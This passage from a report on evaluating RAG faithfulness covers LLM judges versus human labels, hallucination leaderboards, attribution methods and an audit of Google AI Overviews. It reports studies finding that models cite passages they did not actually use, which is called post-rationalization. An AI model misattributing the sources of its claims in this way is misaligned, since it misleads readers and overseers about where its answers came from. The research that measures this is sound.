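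| Document | Kappa, annotators | Kappa, software and annotators | Agreement, software and annotators | Agreement if always "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 0.60 | 0.26 | 90.1% | About 94% |
| Policy brief | 0.62 | −0.01 | 93.1% | About 94% |
| *Alice* | 0.75 | 0.30 | 90.3% | About 92% |

On all three documents, always answering "supported" would have matched the annotators slightly more often than the software did. This is clearest for the policy brief, where the figures imply that the annotators marked about 11 of the 175 statements as unsupported and that the software marked about one, which the annotators had marked as supported.

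Rehman and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the shortage of unsupported statements. They also report Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates, and the software scored 0.89 to 0.93 on it. Kappa is indeed unstable with so few errors to find, but the two annotators faced the same shortage and still reached kappas of 0.60 to 0.75. This suggests that people following the protocol could often identify the same unsupported statements, while the software could not. The judge was a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might do better.

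The average scores were closer. The software's mean faithfulness was 0.83, 0.98 and 0.89 for the three documents, and the annotators' was 0.92, 0.95 and 0.91. The software gave its lowest mean to the anatomy answers, while the annotators gave theirs to the *Alice* answers, by 0.01. On individual questions, the two scores differed by 0.06 to 0.16 on average.

All 90 questions were answerable from the documents, which made unsupported statements rare. A test that included failed retrievals would give the software and the annotators more errors to find. The study also did not test the splitter, because the annotators judged statements the software had already produced. The answers contained about four statements each, so the way they were split could noticeably change the score. If one of four statements is unsupported, faithfulness is 0.75, and splitting one of the supported statements in two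 raises it to 0.80.

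## MEMERAG and FaithJudge: testing automatic judges against human labels

An automatic judge makes mistakes, and an evaluator needs to know how many before relying on its scores. To find out, the evaluator runs the judge on answers that people have labelled as supported or unsupported, then compares its verdicts with those labels.

Such a set usually has more supported answers than unsupported ones, so researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported items and its accuracy on unsupported items. A judge that labels every answer "supported" scores only 50% on this measure.

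The test should also use answers that weren't used to write the judge's instructions. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labelled 540 items by hand and revised the judge's prompt until its verdicts matched those labels more closely. It then tested several models on those items and on 108 held-out ones. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the human labels on both sets, but was too expensive to run on the full dataset.

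### MEMERAG: questions from native speakers in five languages

*MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) introduced a test set in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi. Earlier sets were mostly in English or translated from it, and translated text tends to have simpler grammar and vocabulary than native speakers use. The new set builds on MIRACL, a collection of questions that people wrote in their own languages, with passages from Wikipedia.

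Each question came with five passages, at least one of them relevant. The team dropped questions whose answers change over time, such as who is president of Spain. Five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote the answers. Professional annotators then labelled each sentence in 250 answers per language, for a total of 2,322 sentences.

| Faithfulness label | Detailed labels |
|---|---|
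| Supported | Direct paraphrase, logical conclusion, other |
| Not supported | Adds new information, contradiction, mis-referencing, nuance shift, opinion as fact, wrong reasoning, other |
| Challenging to determine | |

For relevance, annotators chose between "directly answers the question", "adds context to the answer" and "unrelated to the question".

The faithfulness scheme took several attempts. In the first pilot, three annotators chose between "supported" and seven types of error, and agreed very little. With only three error types, agreement was still low, at 0.45 on Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa. The team then wrote a flow chart that led annotators through a fixed series of questions, added the "challenging to determine" label, and replaced the error names with numbers because annotators could misread the names. After these changes, AC1 for the three main labels reached 0.81.

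The next table gives agreement on those main labels. Three annotators judged ten answers per language in the main set. Five annotators judged every answer in a second set, where they could not choose "challenging to determine".

| Language | Main set: sentences | Main set: AC1 | Second set: sentences | Second set: AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 | 0.93 | 226 | 0.83 |
| German | 31 | 0.84 | 272 | 0.75 |
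| Spanish | 20 | 0.91 | 276 | 0.91 |
| French | 23 | 0.89 | 370 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 17 | 0.89 | 208 | 0.91 |

The second set gives more reliable figures, since one changed label shifts the result a good deal when there are only 13 sentences. Annotators agreed much less on the detailed labels, with an AC1 of 0.33 to 0.53 in the second set. They usually agreed that a sentence was unsupported, but agreed less often on what was wrong with it.

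Some of the agreement may come from the annotation tool, in which Llama 3 70B had highlighted sentences that might support each claim. Annotators who see the same highlights may find and overlook the same evidence. Llama 3 70B also wrote some of the answers.

### What the human guidelines added to the judge's prompt

Cruz Blandón and colleagues tested four models as judges. The simplest prompt asked only whether the passages supported the answer. Other versions asked the model to write out its reasoning first, gave it criteria from the annotation guidelines, or did both. The criteria list eight faults that make an answer unsupported, such as changing the level of certainty. These are the balanced accuracies, averaged over the five languages:

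| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.2 90B | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 59.7% | 66.7% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| With reasoning | 61.4% | 68.8% | 59.9% | 62.5% |
| With guidelines | 71.6% | 72.6% | 62.8% | 57.9% |
| With both | 71.7% | 71.8% | 64.4% | 61.6% |

The guidelines raised GPT-4o mini's score by 12 points, and adding reasoning made almost no further difference. Only the smallest model gained more from reasoning. A judge without guidelines has to apply its own standard of support, which may differ from the annotators'.

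The published prompts contain the passages and a piece of the answer, but not the question. One English answer includes the sentence "She co-authored it with Simone Beck and Louisette Bertholle." The question identifies "she" as Julia Child and "it" as her cookbook, so a judge without the question has to guess. One of the eight criteria also requires the answer to address the question, which the judge can't check. Some of the judges' errors may therefore come from the prompt.

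The guidelines helped more in some languages than in others. GPT-4o mini improved from 53.8% to 69.7% in Spanish but only from 72.2% to 73.8% in Hindi. With guidelines and reasoning together, it scored lowest in English. Each language has different questions, so this doesn't show that it judges English badly. Wrong reasoning, one of the hardest errors for judges to detect, affected 10% of the English sentences and under 2% in every other language.

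MEMERAG also breaks down the French results by type of error. With the fullest prompt, GPT-4o mini correctly labeled 87.2% of the supported sentences and 60.3% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 73.7%. It caught 68% of the sentences that added new information and 66% of the contradictions, but only 8 of the 30 nuance shifts. All four judges date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

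### FaithBench and RAGTruth: marking each error in the text

Small changes of meaning are also common in FaithBench, a test set from the company Vectara. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare automatic judges. Vectara has a commercial interest in this work because it sells a RAG platform that includes a paid version of its error detector.

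FaithBench has 75 articles, each with summaries by ten models. Its creators deliberately chose articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed. Annotators marked each faulty span of the summary, linked it to the relevant part of the article, and gave it one of three labels:

- **Unwanted:** the article contradicts the span or doesn't support it.
- **Benign:** the span isn't in the article, but general knowledge supports it.
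- **Questionable:** the right label is unclear.

RAGTruth covers three tasks: summarising articles, answering questions from retrieved passages, and describing local businesses from structured data. Its annotators marked the errors in responses from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

Existing detectors did badly on FaithBench. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini with the prompt from FACTS Grounding, had a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. Vectara's own detector, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), scored 52.6% on whole summaries, barely above chance, and 66.7% when another model first split the summaries into claims. The test was somewhat biased against HHEM, because its disagreements with other detectors helped determine which articles were included.

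### FaithJudge: showing the judge earlier errors on the same text

The team built FaithJudge to do better. It gives a language model the summary to be judged, along with other models' summaries of the same article and the human annotations on those summaries. In the FaithBench test, the model received the nine other annotated summaries but not the annotations for the one it was judging.

| Judge | FACTS Grounding prompt | FaithJudge |
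|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 68.8% | 84.0% |

With FaithJudge, o3-mini flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that people had labelled unwanted (81%) and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). With more examples in the prompt, o3-mini caught more errors and raised only slightly more false alarms.

The examples seem to help because different models may make mistakes about the same part of an article. Tamber and colleagues illustrate the method with a news story about an explosion at a plant making a "reportedly carcinogenic" chemical. The model Grok 3 described the chemical as "carcinogenic" in its summary and changed "no reports of casualties" in an earlier explosion to "no casualties". FaithJudge flagged both changes in certainty, which are similar to the nuance shifts that GPT-4o mini usually missed in MEMERAG.

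The 84.0% excludes the 151 summaries (a fifth of the total) labeled benign or questionable. In a separate test that counted these as errors, balanced accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the FACTS prompt. On RAGTruth, the examples raised balanced accuracy to about 85% on each task, with gains ranging from 3.8 points for question answering to 10 points for business descriptions.

FaithJudge also ranked models more accurately than Vectara's HHEM leaderboard. Of the 45 possible pairs of FaithBench's ten models, the leaderboard ordered 16 differently from the human annotations, and FaithJudge ordered six differently. Ignoring ties, Kendall's tau is 0.29 for the leaderboard and 0.73 for FaithJudge.

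The method needs several human-annotated responses to the same source text. It therefore suits a benchmark, where every new model summarises the same articles, but not a live system, where each question brings new passages that have no annotated responses. The examples may also become less useful if newer models make mistakes that older ones didn't.

### Vectara's leaderboards

Vectara has ranked models with HHEM since 2023. Vectara asks each model to summarise a set of documents using only the information in them, and HHEM scores every summary. A summary counts as hallucinated if its score is below 0.5, and the leaderboard gives the share of such summaries.

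The leading models' scores eventually became so close that Vectara replaced the documents. The original articles had a median length of about 217 words. The current leaderboard uses more than 7,700 unpublished documents of 50 to 24,000 words and a newer detector, HHEM-2.3, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*.

CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) copied these rates from the leaderboard in May 2026:

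| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |

Anthropic's largest model in this table has a higher rate than its smallest. Given how HHEM performed on FaithBench, differences this small may come from the detector's errors as much as the models'. Several companies have released stronger models since May.

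A second leaderboard, Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025), uses FaithJudge with o3-mini as the judge. In July 2025 it ranked 46 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 32 faulty responses out of 511 (6.26%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 34 (6.65%), only two more.

The rates depend heavily on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judges counted 31, 52 and 71 faulty ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash itself gave the lowest count, although it still ranked o3-mini's responses above its own. The ranking of the three models was more stable than the counts, with only first and second place changing.

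### Long passages are harder to label

The people who label a test set have to read all of the retrieved text, so most sets use short passages. In May 2026, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon argued in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that this leaves judges under-tested on the long contexts that RAG systems now use. They introduced TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers with contexts of up to 94,000 characters, compared with a maximum of about 2,800 in RAGTruth's question-answering section.

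Labelling was difficult even after two rounds of training. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right about 89% of the time. The team therefore collected up to six labels for each sentence and used the majority. Agreement between annotators was 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

Another problem is that some test sets contain artificial errors. For HaluEval, researchers instructed a model to write wrong answers. A fine-tuned detector scored an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.663 on TRIVIA+ and 0.671 on RAGTruth, where the errors occurred naturally.

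Chen and colleagues found that every detector they tested did worse on long contexts. The last row of the table gives the share of unfaithful answers in the whole dataset.

| | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, F1 | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B, F1 | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| Unfaithful answers | 40.0% | 36.6% | 27.8% |

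Part of the decline comes from using F1, which falls when there are fewer unfaithful answers to find. Overall, the Claude judge caught 82% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flagged about 29% of the faithful ones. If those rates had held at every context length, its F1 would still have fallen from about 0.73 for short contexts to 0.64 for long ones, which accounts for nearly all of its decline. The fine-tuned model's decline is too large to explain this way, and its training had left out the longest 16% of examples. Long contexts clearly hurt some detectors, but the evidence that they hurt a language-model judge is weak.

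### How wrong labels limit a judge's score

A judge can't get a reliable score from unreliable labels. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong, at random, and that each label is either "supported" or "unsupported". A perfect judge disagrees with every wrong label, so it scores about 90%. More generally, if e is the share of wrong labels:

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − e) + (1 − true accuracy) × e

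The second term counts the cases where the judge agrees with the label because both are wrong. With e = 0.10, a judge that is right 80% of the time scores 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74. Label errors also shrink the differences between judges, so a true gap of five percentage points appears as four.

Chen and colleagues changed 15% of the TRIVIA+ labels in different ways to test the effect. They also replaced the human labels with the Claude judge's verdicts.

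| Labels used to score the judges | Claude judge | Claude judge with three examples | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 74.9% | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| 15% changed at random | 66.4% | 65.6% | 60.5% |
| 15% replaced with dissenting votes | 70.7% | 68.4% | 66.5% |
| 15% replaced with selected annotators' dissenting votes | 72.4% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Claude judge's verdicts | | 93.0% | 68.5% |

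The formula predicts 67.4% for the Claude judge with random changes, close to the measured 66.4%. Dissenting votes lowered the figure less, probably because they occur mostly on difficult answers, where the judge also makes mistakes and sometimes matches the wrong label. Real annotators' errors are likely to resemble dissenting votes, so the formula may overstate the effect of wrong labels in practice.

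The last row is the most worrying. With three examples added to its prompt, the Claude judge agreed with its original version on 93.0% of answers but was right about only 73.8%. A developer who used a language model to label the test set could easily mistake this agreement for accuracy.

Collecting more machine labels doesn't solve the problem. *The RAT* (2026) found that judges on HotpotQA often accepted failures as successes, which overstated how well the system worked. Adding as many as 5,000 of the judges' labels to 200 human-labelled examples could not replace even a modest amount of extra human labelling.

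People also need to label small enough units of text. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that human faithfulness labels in existing benchmarks are unreliable for individual sentences. For that study, one person labelled 492 sentences one at a time. Qwen3-32B, the best judge tested, disagreed with that person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark. Since only one person labelled the sentences, some of those disagreements may be the person's mistakes.

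### Using the judge to withhold an answer

A judge can also run inside a live system and stop an unfaithful answer from reaching the user. The system might then search again, pass the question to a person or decline to answer. This requires accurate verdicts on individual answers, which is harder than comparing systems by rank, as GPT-4o's judgements at TREC showed.

In *Generate but Verify*, Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025) describe a task they call Answering with Faithfulness, in which a system must produce an answer and predict whether the retrieved passages support it. They evaluate the answer and the prediction together, using their own variants of precision and recall.

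Precision, in the usual sense, would be the share of displayed answers that are faithful, and recall would be the share of faithful answers that the system displays. The TRIVIA+ results show how the two trade off. Out of 100 answers, about 35 are unfaithful. The Claude judge would catch about 29 of these and miss six, but it would also wrongly flag about 19 of the 65 faithful answers.

| | Displayed | Withheld |
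|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 46 | 19 |
| Unfaithful | 6 | 29 |

Precision rises from 65% without the judge to 88% with it (46 of 52), but recall falls from 100% to 71% because the judge rejects 19 faithful answers. That may be worthwhile for medical questions but not for a casual search, especially if the only fallback is to decline to answer.

Filice and colleagues show, in theory and in experiments, that improving their two measures also improves applications that use these predictions to choose a fallback. When they applied this to recently published methods, they got better results than the methods had originally achieved. A developer could therefore improve the faithfulness check separately and expect the whole application to benefit.

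## Testing whether the model used the passage it cites

A judge can check whether a passage supports a claim, but not whether the model got the claim from that passage. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also causally influenced what the model wrote. This influence, or reliance, is different from the faithfulness that RAGAS and similar tools score.

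Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have generated the answer from its training and then found a passage that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is identical either way, so it would pass the "according to" test from Attributable to Identified Sources in both cases.

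### Planting the answer's words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that a model that cites only the passages it used should not cite an irrelevant passage while its answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They used 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries, and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each.

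1. The model answers the question and attaches citations to short phrases, typically about four tokens long.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same phrase.

For example, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two passages for the name. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited that passage as well as the original two.

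| Passage that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared in the answer | Altered passage cited for it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The paper's abstract states that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". The 57% is the share of altered passages that were cited in the worst of the three conditions, counting only tests in which the phrase reappeared. Out of all 702 tests in that condition, the share is 39%. Neither figure measures how many of Command R+'s ordinary citations point to unused sources.

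The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ chooses citations partly by matching words. It is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, because the model could have read the actor's name in the right passage and then cited every passage that contained it.

The planted phrase may also have worked as a hint. To check, the researchers took the cases where the model had cited the altered passage and gave the model only that passage. It produced the phrase 14% to 21% of the time. When given only the passages it had originally cited, the model produced the phrase 30% to 41% of the time, so even passages that should have been good evidence often failed this check.

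### Adding a control, and testing search agents

The original study also didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control and ran a similar test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to displace the original source to be cited. In one case, the model wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon summary instead.

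When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in retrieved but uncited passages, the citation moved for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and for 3% on a set of web passages. The control rate was zero. These figures are much lower than 57%, but the model and citation format were different, and Khan and Bhuyan kept the tests in which the planted words did not reappear.

The control made the biggest difference for passages that the model already cited for another sentence. When a citation anywhere in the answer counted, the model cited 79% to 90% of the altered passages, but it cited all of them without the planted words, because the researchers had selected passages that it cited. Wallat and colleagues counted only citations attached to the same phrase, so their 55% doesn't have this problem. With a similarly strict count, Khan and Bhuyan's figures were 11% to 20%.

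They also acknowledge another reading of the results, that a model citing the altered passage may be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words are there. They did not check individual cases by hand. In the Ledger case, the planted fragment doesn't name the role, so the new citation is wrong on either reading, and a good support judge should reject it.

Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model to reason and search. The training rewarded correct final answers but not accurate citations. None of the agents did significantly better than the original model, and R-Search did worse on the web passages, where its citations moved for 5.9% of claims, compared with 2.9% for the original model. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage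 points. However, the agents received fixed passages and could not search, so the results might differ in normal use.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to find which parts switched the citation on or off. Citation depended heavily on whether the question and the document named the same thing, such as Uganda. The internal state at the answer word mattered less than they had expected. This suggests that citing is partly separate from answering, although they did not trace how the model produced the answer. They located the mechanism in one model, using a single document at a time.

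### Changing the facts in the passages

A more direct test is to change the information in the passages and see whether the answer changes too. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date or other number throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded answers that gave neither.

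On 800 questions per model, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share, 15.7%, so size isn't the only factor. The two smallest models often gave no citations. The other four attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages.

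The edits have to be thorough. In an early version, the researchers forgot to change the passage titles, so a model could still read the original year there. This mistake roughly doubled the measured rates.

The result also depends on how false the new value is:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B: from memory | Qwen2.5 14B: from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
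| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may use a passage when it looks plausible and fall back on memory when it doesn't, which is often sensible. The test therefore measures resistance to false information as well as ordinary reliance on the passage. In about a quarter of cases, the 14B model reported the passage's value but objected that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages.

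A model can rely on a passage even when it could have answered from memory. For 220 of the claims, the 7B model could give the right value without any passages, but it still followed the altered passage for 191 of them.

Abbas and colleagues found that entailment models could not distinguish claims made from memory from claims taken from the passages, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. They conclude that support checks are inherently unable to detect the problem, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with it. That explanation doesn't fit their own test, in which the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory. A good support judge should have detected the contradiction, so the result may reflect the weakness of the entailment models more than a limit of support checks. The argument is stronger for ordinary passages, because when the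 passage agrees with the model's memory, there is no discrepancy for a support judge to find.

### Deleting the evidence

The older approach is to delete the evidence and measure how the model's confidence changes. ERASER includes two such tests, designed for models that choose a label and mark the words behind it. DeYoung and colleagues define them as follows:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence with the rationale removed

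sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the rationale alone

Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence is 0.35 without the rationale and 0.85 with only the rationale.

comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

A high comprehensiveness score means the deleted words mattered to the prediction. A low sufficiency score is better because it means the rationale alone leads to almost the same prediction as the full input. Both scores measure the model's behaviour, not whether people would call the rationale sufficient or exhaustive.

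DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of finding the words that a film-review classifier relied on, including attention weights and LIME. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that determine how strongly it combines information from different words. LIME repeatedly deletes random words and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction.

| How the words were chosen | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
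|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| At random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The scores are averages over deletions of 1% to 50% of the words. The words attention picked matched the ones people had marked more closely than LIME's did, but deleting LIME's words changed the prediction more. A method can therefore match people's choices well without identifying the text the model relied on.

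A common objection is that deletion creates text unlike anything the model saw in training. A review with words missing may lower the model's confidence simply because it is garbled. In the example above, suppose deleting the same number of unrelated words lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.70. Then only 0.35 of the 0.55 drop is specific to the rationale.

Random deletion is a useful control for this reason. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) applies it to agents that search a network of linked documents, comparing the effect of removing everything an agent cited with that of removing an equal number of uncited items. Another solution, which DeYoung and colleagues mention but do not use, is to retrain the model on texts with deletions, but the evaluator is then testing a new model instead of the one that gave the answer. In RAG, the objection to deletion is weaker when an evaluator removes a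 whole passage, because the remaining passages are still normal text.

As with necessity scores for gold evidence, deleting one passage can also miss reliance when another contains the same fact.

### ContextCite: removing many random subsets

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many combinations of sentences instead of one piece at a time. For a given statement in an answer, the method works as follows:

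1. Split the retrieved text into sentences.
2. Choose a random subset of sentences to keep, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go.
3. Calculate the probability that the model would write the same statement from the remaining text.
4. Repeat this for other random subsets.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

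The linear model has this form, where v is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if it is absent:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The left side converts a probability p, which lies between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value, which suits a linear model better. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. That is reasonable if a statement depends on only a few sentences, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found it usually does. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to identify the two important sentences out of 98.

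Random subsets also help when evidence is repeated. Suppose the probability is 0.90 if at least one of two sentences is present and 0.35 if both are missing. Removing either sentence alone has no effect, so both would score zero. But half of the random subsets lack the second sentence, and in those the first raises the probability by 0.55, so its average effect is about 0.28. The same is true of the second.

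The method is less reliable when there are many sentences and few removals. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations between users and agents, with a median of 77 sentences and only 64 removals. The data alone could not determine all the weights, so the result depended on the assumption that few sentences matter. Agents are also harder to test because a final answer may depend on an intermediate step that depends on an earlier message. When *Tokengeist* traced influence back step by step, the share of true sources found rose from 41.6% to 85.7% with Qwen2.5-7B.

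ContextCite can identify a sentence that the model misread, which a support judge can't do. If a passage states that a drug failed a trial and the answer claims that it passed, the judge finds no support, while ContextCite should point to the sentence about the trial. If the claim came from the model's memory, ContextCite should give every sentence a low score. But Abbas and colleagues found that ContextCite did no better than chance at identifying claims from memory with Qwen2.5-7B (ROC-AUC 0.507). They suggest that removing a passage measures how much it raises the probability of a claim, not where the claim came from.

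Removal also takes a lot of computation. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove one document at a time and label each document by whether the answer cited it and whether removing it changed the output. With ten documents, this takes about 11 runs per question, so they switched it off for their main evaluation of 7,405 questions. The threshold for counting a document as influential is normally the median score, so about half of the documents pass it by design. Since the system cites at most two, several uncited documents will usually be labeled influential, as seven are in their worked example.

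### When reliance matters

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls support "corroborative" and reliance "contributive", and argues that many applications need both. A reader checking a single fact needs only support. If a trustworthy article states that Heath Ledger played the Joker, it confirms that answer whether or not the model used the article.

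*On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* shows how useful support can be without any measure of reliance. It trained a small model to find the sentences that support an answer after another model has written it. Although this task is called "context attribution", as ContextCite's is, the score is agreement with gold evidence. Twelve people then judged whether answers were correct, with or without highlighted evidence:

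| Highlighted sentences | Average time | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171.8 seconds | 84.1% |
| Chosen by an untrained small model | 163.4 seconds | 77.3% |
| Chosen by the trained model | 148.6 seconds | 86.4% |

Good highlights saved people time, and bad ones seem to have misled them. With 12 participants, however, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage that didn't produce a claim can't really confirm it. This is too strong for a simple fact, but the concern is reasonable when sources disagree. A model that already has an answer may cite the one passage that agrees and omit two that don't. A reader who opens only the cited passage will see the support but not the conflict. Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from memory should either omit the citation or name its memory as the source.

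Developers have a stronger reason to care whether the model used the passage, because they need to predict what the system will do when the documents change. Suppose a shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14. Before the change, a model that read the policy and one that remembered it would give the same supported answer. Afterwards, only the model that reads the policy will be right. *MemoReason* (2026) found that all nine models it tested did worse on questions whose answers had been altered in the document, six of them significantly.

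Models that reason at length may be able to recall more from memory. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found that reasoning let them recall facts they could hardly recall without it. The paper did not test citations, so whether reasoning makes post-rationalization more common is still an open question.

Before release, a developer can test whether the model uses the passages it cites by editing facts in a sample of documents and asking the same questions again. This requires only the system's answers, whereas ContextCite needs probabilities that the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide. Labelling individual citations in a live product is much harder. When Abbas and colleagues tried to flag claims that came from memory, at most 45% of the flags were right.

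## Google AI Overviews: auditing support in a product people use

Unlike a developer, who can edit or remove the passages a system receives and see what changes, someone testing Google's AI Overviews from outside can only run a search and read the summary and the pages it links to. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked thousands of Overviews this way in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* and found that the linked pages did not support 11.0% of the claims.

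### How the audit worked

From 13 March to 21 April 2026, the researchers' software collected trending searches from Google Trends each day and ran them in a US browser with no history. Google showed an Overview for 7,583 of the 55,393 searches (13.7%). The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Just over half of the searches were about sport, so the results represent popular, fast-moving topics better than everyday searches.

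The audit then followed three steps:

1. The software saved each Overview and the text of the pages it cited, typically about eight. It skipped social media and video sites.
2. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, split the Overview into self-contained claims. Its instructions were to leave out opinions, vague statements and advice to the reader.
3. The same model compared each claim with the full text of every page the Overview cited, and chose one of five labels.

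This produced labels for 98,020 claims from 7,491 Overviews.

| Label | Meaning | Share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports it | 84.61% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.36% | The 2026 Oscars should end at about 10:30 p.m. (The pages gave the previous year's end time and the usual length.) |
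| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.39% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. (One page gave 2023.) |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.66% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. (The pages described a fly-by.) |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 6.98% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. |

The 11.0% is the sum of the last three rows, so it depends on which claims the researchers counted as unsupported. The claim about the Oscars would probably fail the "according to" test from Attributable to Identified Sources, because no page gave an end time for 2026. If vague claims counted as unsupported, the figure would be 15.4%. If ambiguous claims counted as supported, since at least one page agrees with them, it would be 9.6%.

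The figure also depends on whether support is measured per claim or per Overview. Only 41.9% of the Overviews had support for every claim.

### How reliable is the 11%?

Two annotators checked both of Grok's tasks. In a sample of 100 Overviews, 24 of the 1,379 claims Grok extracted were faulty, but it missed 273 facts, about one in six. The audit did not test whether the cited pages supported the facts Grok missed.

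The annotators also relabelled 100 of the verdicts, 20 for each label. Kappa between the annotators was 0.94, and after they resolved their disagreements, their labels matched Grok's on 98 verdicts. All 60 sampled "ambiguous", "incorrect" and "omitted" verdicts were right. The two errors were among the 40 "clear" and "vague" verdicts, and both were too favourable.

Those 40 verdicts matter most for the headline figure because they represent 89% of all claims. If one in 20 of the claims that Grok accepted lacked support, the unsupported share would rise from 11.0% to about 15.5%. Xu and colleagues do not specify whether either error confused a supported claim with an unsupported one, and 40 verdicts are too few to estimate well how often Grok accepted unsupported claims.

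It is also unclear how thoroughly the annotators checked "omitted" verdicts for support that Grok had missed. They judged each claim against the pages that Grok had matched to it, but Grok was instructed to list no pages for an omitted claim.

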